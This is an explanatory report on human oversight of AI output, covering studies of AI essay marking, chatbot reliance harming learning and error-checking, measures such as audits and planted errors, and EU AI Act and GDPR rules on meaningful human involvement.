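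The University of Cambridge (2026) warns that AI marking of undergraduate essays "underestimates brilliance". It reports that, on average, every AI system gave several points less to essays that a person had marked at 75 and several points more to those marked at 50. These errors partly cancel out in a class average, so a teacher who checked only the average would not notice them.

### What teachers say they do

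Teachers are wary of AI marking. The Greek teachers rated their willingness to let AI grade at −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, although 48% used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons. Even so, their marks stayed closer to a harsh suggested mark when it was labelled as AI-generated, another example of people relying on a system they say they don't trust.

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 teachers in Washington State who tried an AI grading tool with their classes. In the median classroom, the tool graded 92% of submitted work. Teachers distrusted its scores but often used its written comments as a first draft. Some errors were obvious, such as when the tool marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on a test worth 10 points.

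Students also helped check the AI's output. One English teacher's students questioned their grades because the comments were so positive and the scores so low. But if a wrong score were plausible and matched the comments, neither the student nor the teacher would get such a warning. Some of the AI's feedback also reached students unchecked, because teachers could let students see it and resubmit their work before the teacher had reviewed the feedback.

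Interviews in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) suggest that many teachers hand marking over to AI when they have a clear standard to check it against. One teacher accepted AI marks for multiple-choice questions, and for other work only if the AI had the full marking criteria. Several government-school teachers refused AI marking even for quizzes with an answer key, because they thought students expected to see the teacher's own effort. One objection was that an AI system might fail a student who had been in hospital, because it had no information about the illness. A teacher who reviews the mark could correct that, but only if they think about whose work it is.

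Teachers can avoid anchoring on an AI mark by giving their own first, though this saves no marking time. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) proposes using AI as a "second grader" that flags inconsistencies, and the Cambridge team suggests that large gaps between human and AI marks could show which work needs another look.

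Teachers save some time when AI marks first and they review only the doubtful answers, though perhaps less than schools hope. AlGhamdi describes a study of a university calculus exam in which GPT-5's marks agreed well with those of teaching assistants only after a filter removed the uncertain cases. With the strictest settings, people still had to mark about 70% of the answers.

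## Whether reliance on AI weakens the skill needed to check it

A teacher who lets AI mark essays for years may become worse at noticing when a mark is wrong, and a student who gets every answer from a chatbot may never learn enough to notice. The argument behind this worry runs as follows:

1. People need some skill at a task to catch an AI system's errors in it.
2. They build and keep that skill by doing the task themselves.
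3. If an AI system does the task for them, they get less practice.
4. People who rely on AI therefore become worse at catching its errors.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same concern. It cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice that pilots use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed.

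To test whether skill helps people check AI answers, researchers need to show the same wrong answers to people with different levels of skill. Results so far are mixed. In Steinbach and colleagues' study, learners who knew more maths recognised false feedback more often, but in Pitts and colleagues' study, programming knowledge did not significantly predict how many flawed suggestions students followed. Few people doubt that practice builds skill. To test whether AI help replaces the practice that matters, researchers can give it to a randomly chosen group, remove it and then test everyone unaided. Most studies stop there, but showing that reliance on AI weakens people's ability to check it requires a different test, in which both groups look for errors in an AI system's output.

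### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Bastani and colleagues ran their trial in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, then students practised on set problems and took an exam without aids. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their notes and textbook, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a guarded version. For each problem, the guarded chatbot had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes. It was instructed to give hints but never the full solution.

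| Average score out of 100 | No AI | Plain chatbot | Guarded chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28.4 | 42.1 (48% higher) | 64.5 (127% higher) |
| Exam without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 (17% lower) | 31.7 (no significant difference) |

The 17% is a fall of 5.4 points out of 100, with a margin of error that runs from about 1 point to 10.

Bastani and colleagues tested how often the plain chatbot was wrong by sending it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time. It used a faulty method 42% of the time and made an arithmetic error 8% of the time.

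These errors don't seem to explain the lower exam scores. If the chatbot's faulty methods had misled students, they should have done especially badly on the matching exam problems, but the researchers found no evidence of this. Students apparently copied the answers without learning the method, whether it was right or wrong, and so missed the practice.

In the researchers' regression of practice scores, students with the plain chatbot scored about 36 points more than students without AI on problems the chatbot always got right, and about 9 points less on problems where its method was always wrong. The scores of students without AI show roughly how the others could have done alone, so some students must have accepted wrong answers to problems they were able to solve. The chatbot's arithmetic errors also hurt scores about as much as its faulty methods, although they should have been easier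 to spot. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were either unable to detect the errors or unwilling to make the effort. These results suggest that unwillingness was at least part of the problem.

Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with the guarded one wrongly thought it had improved their exam results. People who don't notice a gap in their knowledge have little reason to check AI answers more carefully.

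Students took the exam right after the practice, so the trial measured what they failed to learn in one lesson. It can't show whether experienced teachers or service workers lose a skill they already have.

### Ten minutes with an AI assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after a much shorter time. They recruited 1,222 people for three online experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had a GPT-5-based assistant that already had the correct solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone, any of which they could skip.

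| | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this filter by copying. They excluded 6 of the 191 people with AI and 43 of the 163 without it. In the second experiment, they instead screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

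Ten minutes is too short for people to forget how to add fractions. The group with AI had practised less, but its members may also have been less willing to work out answers that AI had just been supplying. They skipped more problems, but this can account for at most about half of the gap in each experiment. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, so people with a job or a grade at stake might try harder.

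In the second experiment, 61% of participants with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this gap does not show that asking for hints protects people. Those who said they had ignored it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had it, although neither group had used AI. The people who chose each approach evidently differed in ways that the earlier test had not detected.

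Giving up sooner would also make someone a worse checker, since a reviewer often has to keep looking after a first check finds nothing. But the experiments didn't test this, and the assistant's answers were correct, so participants had no errors to catch.

### Chess players who knew the help was bad for them

Knowledge at Wharton describes a longer study by Stefanos Poulidis and two of the researchers from the Turkish trial, in which more than 200 chess club members trained on a computer for 12 weeks. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone received an alert when a position contained an especially good move, and saw the move afterwards if they had missed it. One randomly chosen group also had a button they could press at any time to reveal the best move.

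Players with the button improved by 30% and those without it by 64%. The difference remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks later. Poulidis's INSEAD Knowledge article, *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, reports that players pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last. Pressing it harmed their learning most in positions that were difficult but within their reach, and made little difference in trivial or hopeless ones.

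The players understood what they were doing, and one told the researchers that using the button wouldn't help them win games against humans later. Stronger players overused it too. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less from having the button, but they still learned less than similar players without it. Telling students or employees that too much AI help will weaken their skills may therefore change little if the help remains one click away.

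Both groups improved at chess. Because no group trained without AI, the study does not show whether either kind of AI help was worse than practising alone. Players with the button also finished 24% fewer training games, which may explain part of the gap.

Most studies of other kinds of learning have had similar results. Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test and saved no significant time. In an experiment by Barcaui, summarised in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million learning interactions from ten years of records on the online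 maths platform ALEKS. They conclude that generative AI has reduced both the time students spend on problems and the knowledge they gain from them. This result comes from ordinary use on a large scale, but other changes in schools over those years could partly explain it.

People's work with AI can also make it hard to tell how much they have learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that participants' scores with AI systematically overestimated how well they did later without it. A school or company that sees only assisted work could easily miss a decline in skill.

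### When AI help builds skill

AI help need not lower exam scores. In the Turkish trial, the guarded chatbot neither lowered nor raised them, and other trials have found gains. *StudentBench* compared AI and human tutoring for the GRE, and students took the final test without AI. After an hour with an AI tutor, students' scores had risen by about 6 percentage points more than those of students who had watched unrelated videos, or up to two more correct answers out of 27. AI and human tutoring were equivalent for the two sections of the test combined and for the mathematical section, but the researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal section alone.

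De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, report a World Bank trial in nine Nigerian secondary schools. Students aged about 15 who won a place could attend twelve after-school English sessions, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then based on GPT-4. On a paper test without AI, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than students who did not win a place, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also did better in their regular English exam, which covered the whole year's material.

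The size of the gain is uncertain. Only 64% of the students with a place and 50% of the others took the final test, although the effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for this. Excluding one large school also reduced the effect on the whole test, which included digital skills and knowledge of AI, from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations.

StudentBench and the Nigerian trial contradict the Turkish one less than they seem to, because their comparison groups differed. Turkish students without a chatbot spent the same time practising the same problems, whereas StudentBench's comparison group watched videos unrelated to the exam and the Nigerian one got no extra lessons. An AI tutor can be better than not studying and still be worse than practising alone. StudentBench's comparison with human tutors is stronger evidence for AI tutoring, because an hour of individual teaching is a demanding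 standard. Service workers who were faster during AI outages than before they had an assistant also seem to have learned from it.

### Who does the solving

The helpful and harmful tools seem to differ mainly in whether learners still have to solve the problems. The chess study is the best evidence for this, since the two groups' software differed only in the button. StudentBench's tutors gave students practice problems, and in the mathematical sessions students who answered more of them correctly also tended to gain more. In Nigeria, the chatbot was prompted to act as a tutor and not simply provide answers.

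Accuracy probably matters less for this kind of harm. Unlike the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial, the guarded one had the right solutions and withheld them, so the trial alone can't separate the effects of these two differences. But Liu and colleagues' assistant also had the right answers, and people still did worse after using it. A more accurate model would therefore not remove the problem if it still gave the answer on request.

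Who controls the help also matters. The chess players with the button got the same alerts as everyone else and chose to skip the difficult part. Students using a commercial chatbot's learning mode can do the same by opening an ordinary chatbot in another tab. Students in the Turkish classes couldn't, because a teacher and a member of the research staff made sure they used nothing else.

The Nigerian sessions also depended on teachers, who introduced each topic and kept students on task. The World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI* says teachers also helped students identify the chatbot's false statements and avoid relying on it too much. It acknowledges that the chatbot's effect can't be separated from the effects of the teachers, the lesson plans and working in pairs.

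The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reaches a similar view in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*. It cites evidence that students with general-purpose chatbots often produce better work than their peers but lose this advantage, or fall behind, in exams without AI. Tools designed or used with a clear teaching purpose tend to produce lasting gains.

The OECD goes further than this evidence in its warnings. It says that handing mental work to chatbots risks "metacognitive laziness", meaning that people stop planning and monitoring their own thinking, and that this may hold back skills in the long run. Fan and colleagues also use the phrase in a study of 117 people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that ChatGPT users in that study monitored themselves less, but that there was no detectable difference in what they learned. The OECD also warns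 of weaker stamina, attention and perseverance. Liu and colleagues' results on skipping give this some support, but they cover only a period of minutes.

The OECD advises governments to ensure that AI doesn't "reduce teacher professional judgement", but it presents no measured loss of judgement to support this advice. Its evidence on teaching concerns how well people perform while using AI, such as inexperienced tutors who taught better with a specialised assistant. Any loss could affect many teachers, since 37% of those in lower secondary schools used AI for work in 2024.

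### Whether people become worse at catching errors

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before they began to use AI routinely, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterward. But the study included only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Even if the doctors did become worse at finding adenomas by themselves, that would not mean they had become worse at noticing when the AI was wrong.

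*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring how well people detect false content. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the truth, and then judged new items alone. They were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help. Their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

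The trend implies that people's accuracy on fake news items fell by about 26 points over the four weeks, while their accuracy on real news hardly changed. If this happened to a reviewer, they would still approve good drafts but miss more of the bad ones, so their approval rate would rise. According to Conner-Simons in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, about a quarter of participants felt they were getting better.

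The study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so the decline may have had another cause, such as participants tiring of the task. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues accept that fatigue or short-term dependence may explain part of the larger drop. They had also removed the news items that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so participants were looking for other people's falsehoods and had little chance to catch the chatbot's own.

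*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed AI users over three surveys and refers to an erosion of "verification competence", but it measured how confident people felt about checking, not how many errors they found. Confidence is a poor measure of that skill, since Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they used a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

Unaided performance is not a reliable substitute either, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. One problem in the Turkish trial asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The answer is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. If a chatbot gave 2x − 3y + 12 = 0, a student who had forgotten how to find the line could still put in the point's coordinates, get −1 instead of 0 and see that the answer was wrong. Similarly, a service worker who can no longer write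 a good reply can still look up the refund rule. But a person also needs a doubt or a habit to prompt the check, and an unaided test doesn't measure either.

Even if a loss of unaided skill reduced checking skill by the same proportion, the effect could be moderate. Suppose that 5% of an AI system's answers are wrong and that a reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 50%, a drop of 17%, which matches the relative drop in the Turkish exam scores. The share of answers with uncaught errors would rise from 2% to 2.5%. Lowering the system's error rate to 4% would bring that share back to 2%, as long as the reviewer didn't also become less attentive.

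To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign people to work with or without AI for several months, then show both groups the same AI answers, some with planted errors. They would need to count the right answers people rejected as well as the errors they caught, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Running the test both with and without an instruction to look for errors would help separate lost skill from lost effort.

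StudentBench already collects some of the data needed to answer this question. Students could press a button to dispute the AI tutor's answer to a practice problem. They disputed about 11% of the answers that one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, gave to math problems. The researchers did not check which of the disputed answers were wrong.

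## Measures meant to keep human checking effective

A button for disputing an AI tutor's answers, like the one in *StudentBench*, is useful only if students press it more often for wrong answers than for right ones. Other measures that encourage checking should likewise help people catch a larger share of wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones, and the benefit should be worth the extra time. Few common measures have been shown to meet these criteria, mostly because they haven't been tested this way.

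### Warnings

The easiest measure to adopt is a notice that the AI system can make mistakes. Such a notice doesn't help people decide which answers to check, and neither does a hedge on every answer.

In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a warning about AI mistakes on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo. The pupils practised simultaneous equations with software in which a cartoon fox, Maddox, gave hints and feedback. Three times during practice, a pop-up told some pupils that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw a pop-up that only asked them to read Maddox's messages carefully. Both groups had the same interruption, so any difference between them should come from the mention of mistakes.

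The warned pupils asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or in time spent on each step.

Surprisingly, pupils asked for more hints after being warned that the hints might be wrong. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have wanted to clarify hints they doubted, or that the warning made them more aware of their own uncertainty. They acknowledge that some pupils may simply have been overusing the hints. In any of these cases, a pupil who asks Maddox again is still relying on it, just as a customer who asks a company's chatbot the same question twice is still relying on the chatbot.

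The experiment could not show whether warned pupils catch more errors, because the researchers had written all the hints in advance and all were correct. Many pupils also missed the final test because of cancelled classes, so there are no results on learning. The warning clearly changed what pupils did, unlike the notice about ChatGPT's mistakes given to medical students, but it may not have improved the pupils' checking.

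### Explanations and sources

An AI system can support its answer with an explanation, which gives the reader reasons to believe the answer, or with the source it used, which the reader can compare with it.

Irons and colleagues tested both on 162 people in the United States who checked AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant to the answer, and a third saw an explanation by a language model. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from the acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

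| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a company that measured only accuracy and speed would probably choose the explanations. But people who read the explanations missed more than half of the errors. They also trusted the AI system that produced the answers more than the other groups did, although they rated the explanations no more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or the paragraphs.

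The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they instructed that model to justify the answer. Although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, participants often read a defence of the answer when they expected an independent check. Explanations might persuade people less if the model had to argue both for and against each answer.

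For longer answers (lists and summaries), people given explanations were less accurate than those given the full article. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. Summaries take the most effort to check, and participants may have relied on the explanation instead of checking for themselves.

But readers who saw the short extracts also rejected about one right answer in six. They couldn't open the rest of the article, and some may have rejected any answer that the three paragraphs didn't fully confirm. These rejections matter more when errors are rare. If only 2% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, readers with extracts would catch about 0.8 more errors per 100 answers than readers with explanations, but would also reject about 14 more right answers. Letting readers open the full source when an extract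 leaves them unsure should reduce the number of right answers they reject.

People often read sources that are easy to reach. Warren and colleagues had 208 people judge an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, half of which it got wrong. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, people followed them 10% to 28% of the time.

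Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Neither explaining the verdict nor explaining the AI's uncertainty significantly changed these figures. However, explanations made participants less likely to open all the evidence, with 55% to 57% doing so, compared with 83% of those given no explanation.

We can't tell from these results how much the evidence reduced overreliance, because every group had it. Participants could choose to "do more research" without penalty instead of using the verdict, so they had little reason to accept a verdict they doubted. A service worker with customers waiting would have more reason to accept one. Easy access to evidence also introduced a new source of error. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document's reliability by whether it contained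 statistics.

An explanation seems to help when readers can check its steps against something else. One participant in Warren and colleagues' study spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations alongside the evidence. A student can check a step in a calculation the same way. But when readers have only the explanation, it mostly gives them reasons to agree, as happened when tutors judging examples of praise saw written reasoning.

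An AI system's explanation can be readable and persuasive without describing how the system reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between explanations that seem plausible, those that help people with a task and those that are faithful to the model's process. Even a faithful explanation is not enough for a checker, because it may accurately describe reasoning based on an outdated refund policy.

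This evidence favours having company chatbots show the relevant policy paragraph next to the answer. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt a link to the page that contradicted its answer. If the chat had included the sentence ruling out claims after travel, the conflict would have been much harder to miss.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing step interrupts people before they can accept an AI's suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

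In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think before accepting an answer, to AI advice. Their 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to lower its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one version, participants chose an answer before they saw the suggestion and could then change it. In another they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third they saw it only if they asked for it. Analysed together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion alongside an explanation or a confidence rating.

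People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work, so they may be least useful to the reviewers who most need prompting. A company that chose its reviewers' software based on their preferences could easily reject the design that best reduces overreliance.

Newer tests with language models are less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people logic questions and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures. Everyone answered alone first, then saw a model's advice and answered again. Some versions of the advice carried a disclaimer or highlighted uncertain parts, and one left out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. These changes reduced overreliance, which can happen when people follow less advice of any kind,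 but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), Katherine Collins and colleagues made people click an extra button to see a model's answers on certain topics, and reminded them how their own expertise compared with the model's. This also changed how people used the model on topics without the button, so such measures can affect how people use answers that need no extra checking.

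People who answer before seeing the AI's answer are still influenced by it. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* recorded their own estimates first and still moved about halfway towards the AI's. Answering first mainly helps people notice when they disagree with the AI, so it does little when both answers are wrong in the same way.

Customer service software could show a worker the customer's order and the relevant policy, ask whether a refund is due, and only then reveal the AI's draft reply. If this step adds 10 seconds to each of 300 replies a day, the worker loses 50 minutes. If it appears only for the 10% of replies that state a price, a deadline or a right to a refund, the worker loses five minutes. For students, the extra effort of working out an answer before seeing the AI's may be worthwhile in itself, since they learn by solving the problem.

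### Auditing approved replies

An audit can show how well the checking works, which the measures above are meant to improve. Suppose reviewers approve 1,000 AI-written replies. A second person rechecks 50 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 2 are wrong. The best estimate is that 4% of the approved replies, or 40, were wrong.

Two errors give only a very rough estimate, however. If only 6 of the 1,000 replies were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain at least two of them about 3% of the time, and if 134 were wrong, it would contain two or fewer about 3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 6 to 134 wrong replies, so the company can't tell whether about one approved reply in 170 is wrong or more than one in eight.

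The catch rate is just as uncertain. If the reviewers had also corrected 60 wrong drafts and missed an estimated 40, their catch rate would be 60%. It would be 91% with 6 missed errors and 31% with 134.

A larger sample narrows the range. If the second person rechecked 400 replies and found 16 errors, the estimate would still be 40, but the range would be about 27 to just under 60. At three minutes per reply, this would take 20 hours instead of two and a half. A company could also combine small weekly samples over several months, as long as neither the AI system nor the reviewers' work changed much.

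These figures assume that the auditor finds every error in the sample. If the auditor found only 80% of them, the corrected estimate would rise to 50. Auditors should therefore work from the company's actual policy and the customer's records, and should not know what the reviewer thought of the reply. The sample also has to include conversations that nobody questioned.

### Planting errors

A company can measure what share of errors reviewers catch by mixing known errors into the drafts they see. Airport security scanners do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes the same kind of exercise for people who use AI advice.

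The main difficulty is planting errors that resemble real ones. Irons and colleagues asked the language model that had written the correct answers to write plausible but incorrect ones too, then edited these to match the correct answers in format and detail so that participants couldn't recognise them by their style. A company could copy this method, but real errors from past audits would be a better source, because the mistakes a model invents on request may differ from those it makes by accident.

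Planted errors give more information per check than a random audit because every one tests the reviewer. Even so, if reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range is 50% to 70%. A sample of 100 is enough to compare a whole team before and after a change, but often too small to rank individual workers.

Planting errors in drafts might also improve checking. If 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the company adds 40 drafts with planted errors, about one draft in 21 contains an error instead of one in 100. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, at least in visual search. But nobody seems to have shown that this works for AI-written replies, and reviewers could learn to spot the planted errors while still missing real ones.

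If a reviewer approves a draft with a planted error, the software must stop the error from reaching the customer or student. Reviewers should know that errors are planted, even if they don't know which drafts contain them, because a secret test would damage trust between workers and managers. Knowing this could make reviewers more careful, so the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

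Teachers could openly use an AI tutor's past mistakes as correction exercises. Nagashima and colleagues cite research in which pupils gained a deeper understanding from correcting worked solutions that contained errors than from studying only correct ones. It is unclear whether pupils who find errors in an exercise would also look for them in their homework.

### How much to review, and which cases

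A limit on a reviewer's workload should be based on how long a proper check takes. The times in Irons and colleagues' experiment work out to about 79 answers an hour with the full article, 109 with the extracts and 142 with explanations. A target of 140 an hour for similar work would in effect rule out opening the source. The right number for refund replies would be different, but a company can find it by timing careful checks and comparing the share of errors caught at different workloads. Published studies of AI-written customer replies don't include this comparison.

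A company that can't review every answer can have people check the ones the AI system rates as least certain. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the 200 least certain answers contain 28 of these errors. Reviewers who caught 80% of the errors in this group would stop about 22. If they read all 1,000 answers and their catch rate fell to 50%, they would stop only 20 and have five times as much to read. Errors would also be more common in the smaller group, at 14% compared with 4% of all answers, which should help reviewers stay alert.

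Reviewers never see the other 12 errors, because the system states them with confidence. A random audit of the remaining 800 replies can show whether the number of such errors is growing. Some topics may also deserve review regardless of the system's confidence, because an error about a legal deadline does much more harm than one about the colour of a jacket.

For live conversations, the equivalent is to alert the supervisor before the customer becomes angry. Better incentives can support any of these arrangements, since a worker who loses money by checking will probably check less.

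### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14 (European Commission, *Article 14*), the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

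Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output automatically or rely on it too much. Awareness is a weak requirement, because much of the evidence on overreliance, though not Moffatt's case, comes from people who knew that the AI could be wrong. Skitka's students, for example, still followed most of the aid's wrong directives. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it doesn't specify how a provider should show that they catch errors.

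The EU AI Act usually requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for exam marks.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the school decides how many marks a teacher must review in an evening. The Act does place some duties on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems must still meet specific requirements on competence and training.

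### Which tutors and chatbots count as high-risk

The Act lists high-risk uses in its Annex III. Limante (2026) sets out the four in education:

- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

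The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives examples of which AI systems count as high-risk. A system that proposes marks for work that counts towards a final grade is high-risk, and so is a learning assistant that reports on students' progress, if teachers use the reports to decide on grades. A language app that students choose to use is not high-risk, nor is a pronunciation tool whose feedback only the student uses, or a university chatbot that answers general questions about admission.

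An AI tutor that only gives hints during practice would probably also fall outside the high-risk category, but the line is unclear. The Act's wording covers evaluations that steer learning, and a tutor that chooses the next exercise based on a student's mistakes arguably does that. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that its examples are not exhaustive.

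According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the draft guidelines, so a school can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a teacher approve each mark. However, the Commission would exempt a tool that looks for inconsistencies in marks teachers have already given. A tool that marked the essays itself to provide a second opinion might not qualify. Some systems therefore face lighter rules when the human judges first, which is also the better order for avoiding anchoring.

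Annex III does not list ordinary customer service as a high-risk use, so a chatbot that explains an airline's refund rules should not need human oversight under Article 14. A bank's system that assessed customers' creditworthiness would need it, even if it did so through a chat window. According to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, since 2 August 2026 chatbots of any risk level have had to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure does not help customers check the chatbot's answers.

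### When the rules apply

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before then, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Type of AI system | Date from which the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including education | 2 December 2027 |
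| Products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready, so companies should not count on another delay.

Other high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private school could keep using a marking tool introduced in early 2027 without meeting the new rules, unless the tool's design changed significantly. AI products change so often that many will probably lose this exemption, but providers have a reason to argue that their updates are minor.

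The same amendment weakened the original Act's requirement that all providers and deployers ensure their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now only have to take measures to support that literacy. A training session on automation bias might meet the new requirement even if staff catch no more errors afterwards.

### Meaningful human involvement in data protection law

Data protection law also addresses whether a human had any real part in a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

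Under official EU guidelines from 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement, for example by having an employee click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, though the guidelines say less about the reviewer's time and motives.

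In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to close several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA can itself be making an automated decision when it calculates a credit score, if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. An AI system's output can thus fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender's staff rely heavily on it, even though a person formally makes the final decision.

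Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act also loosened the rules on such decisions, generally permitting them if people can get information, give their views, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

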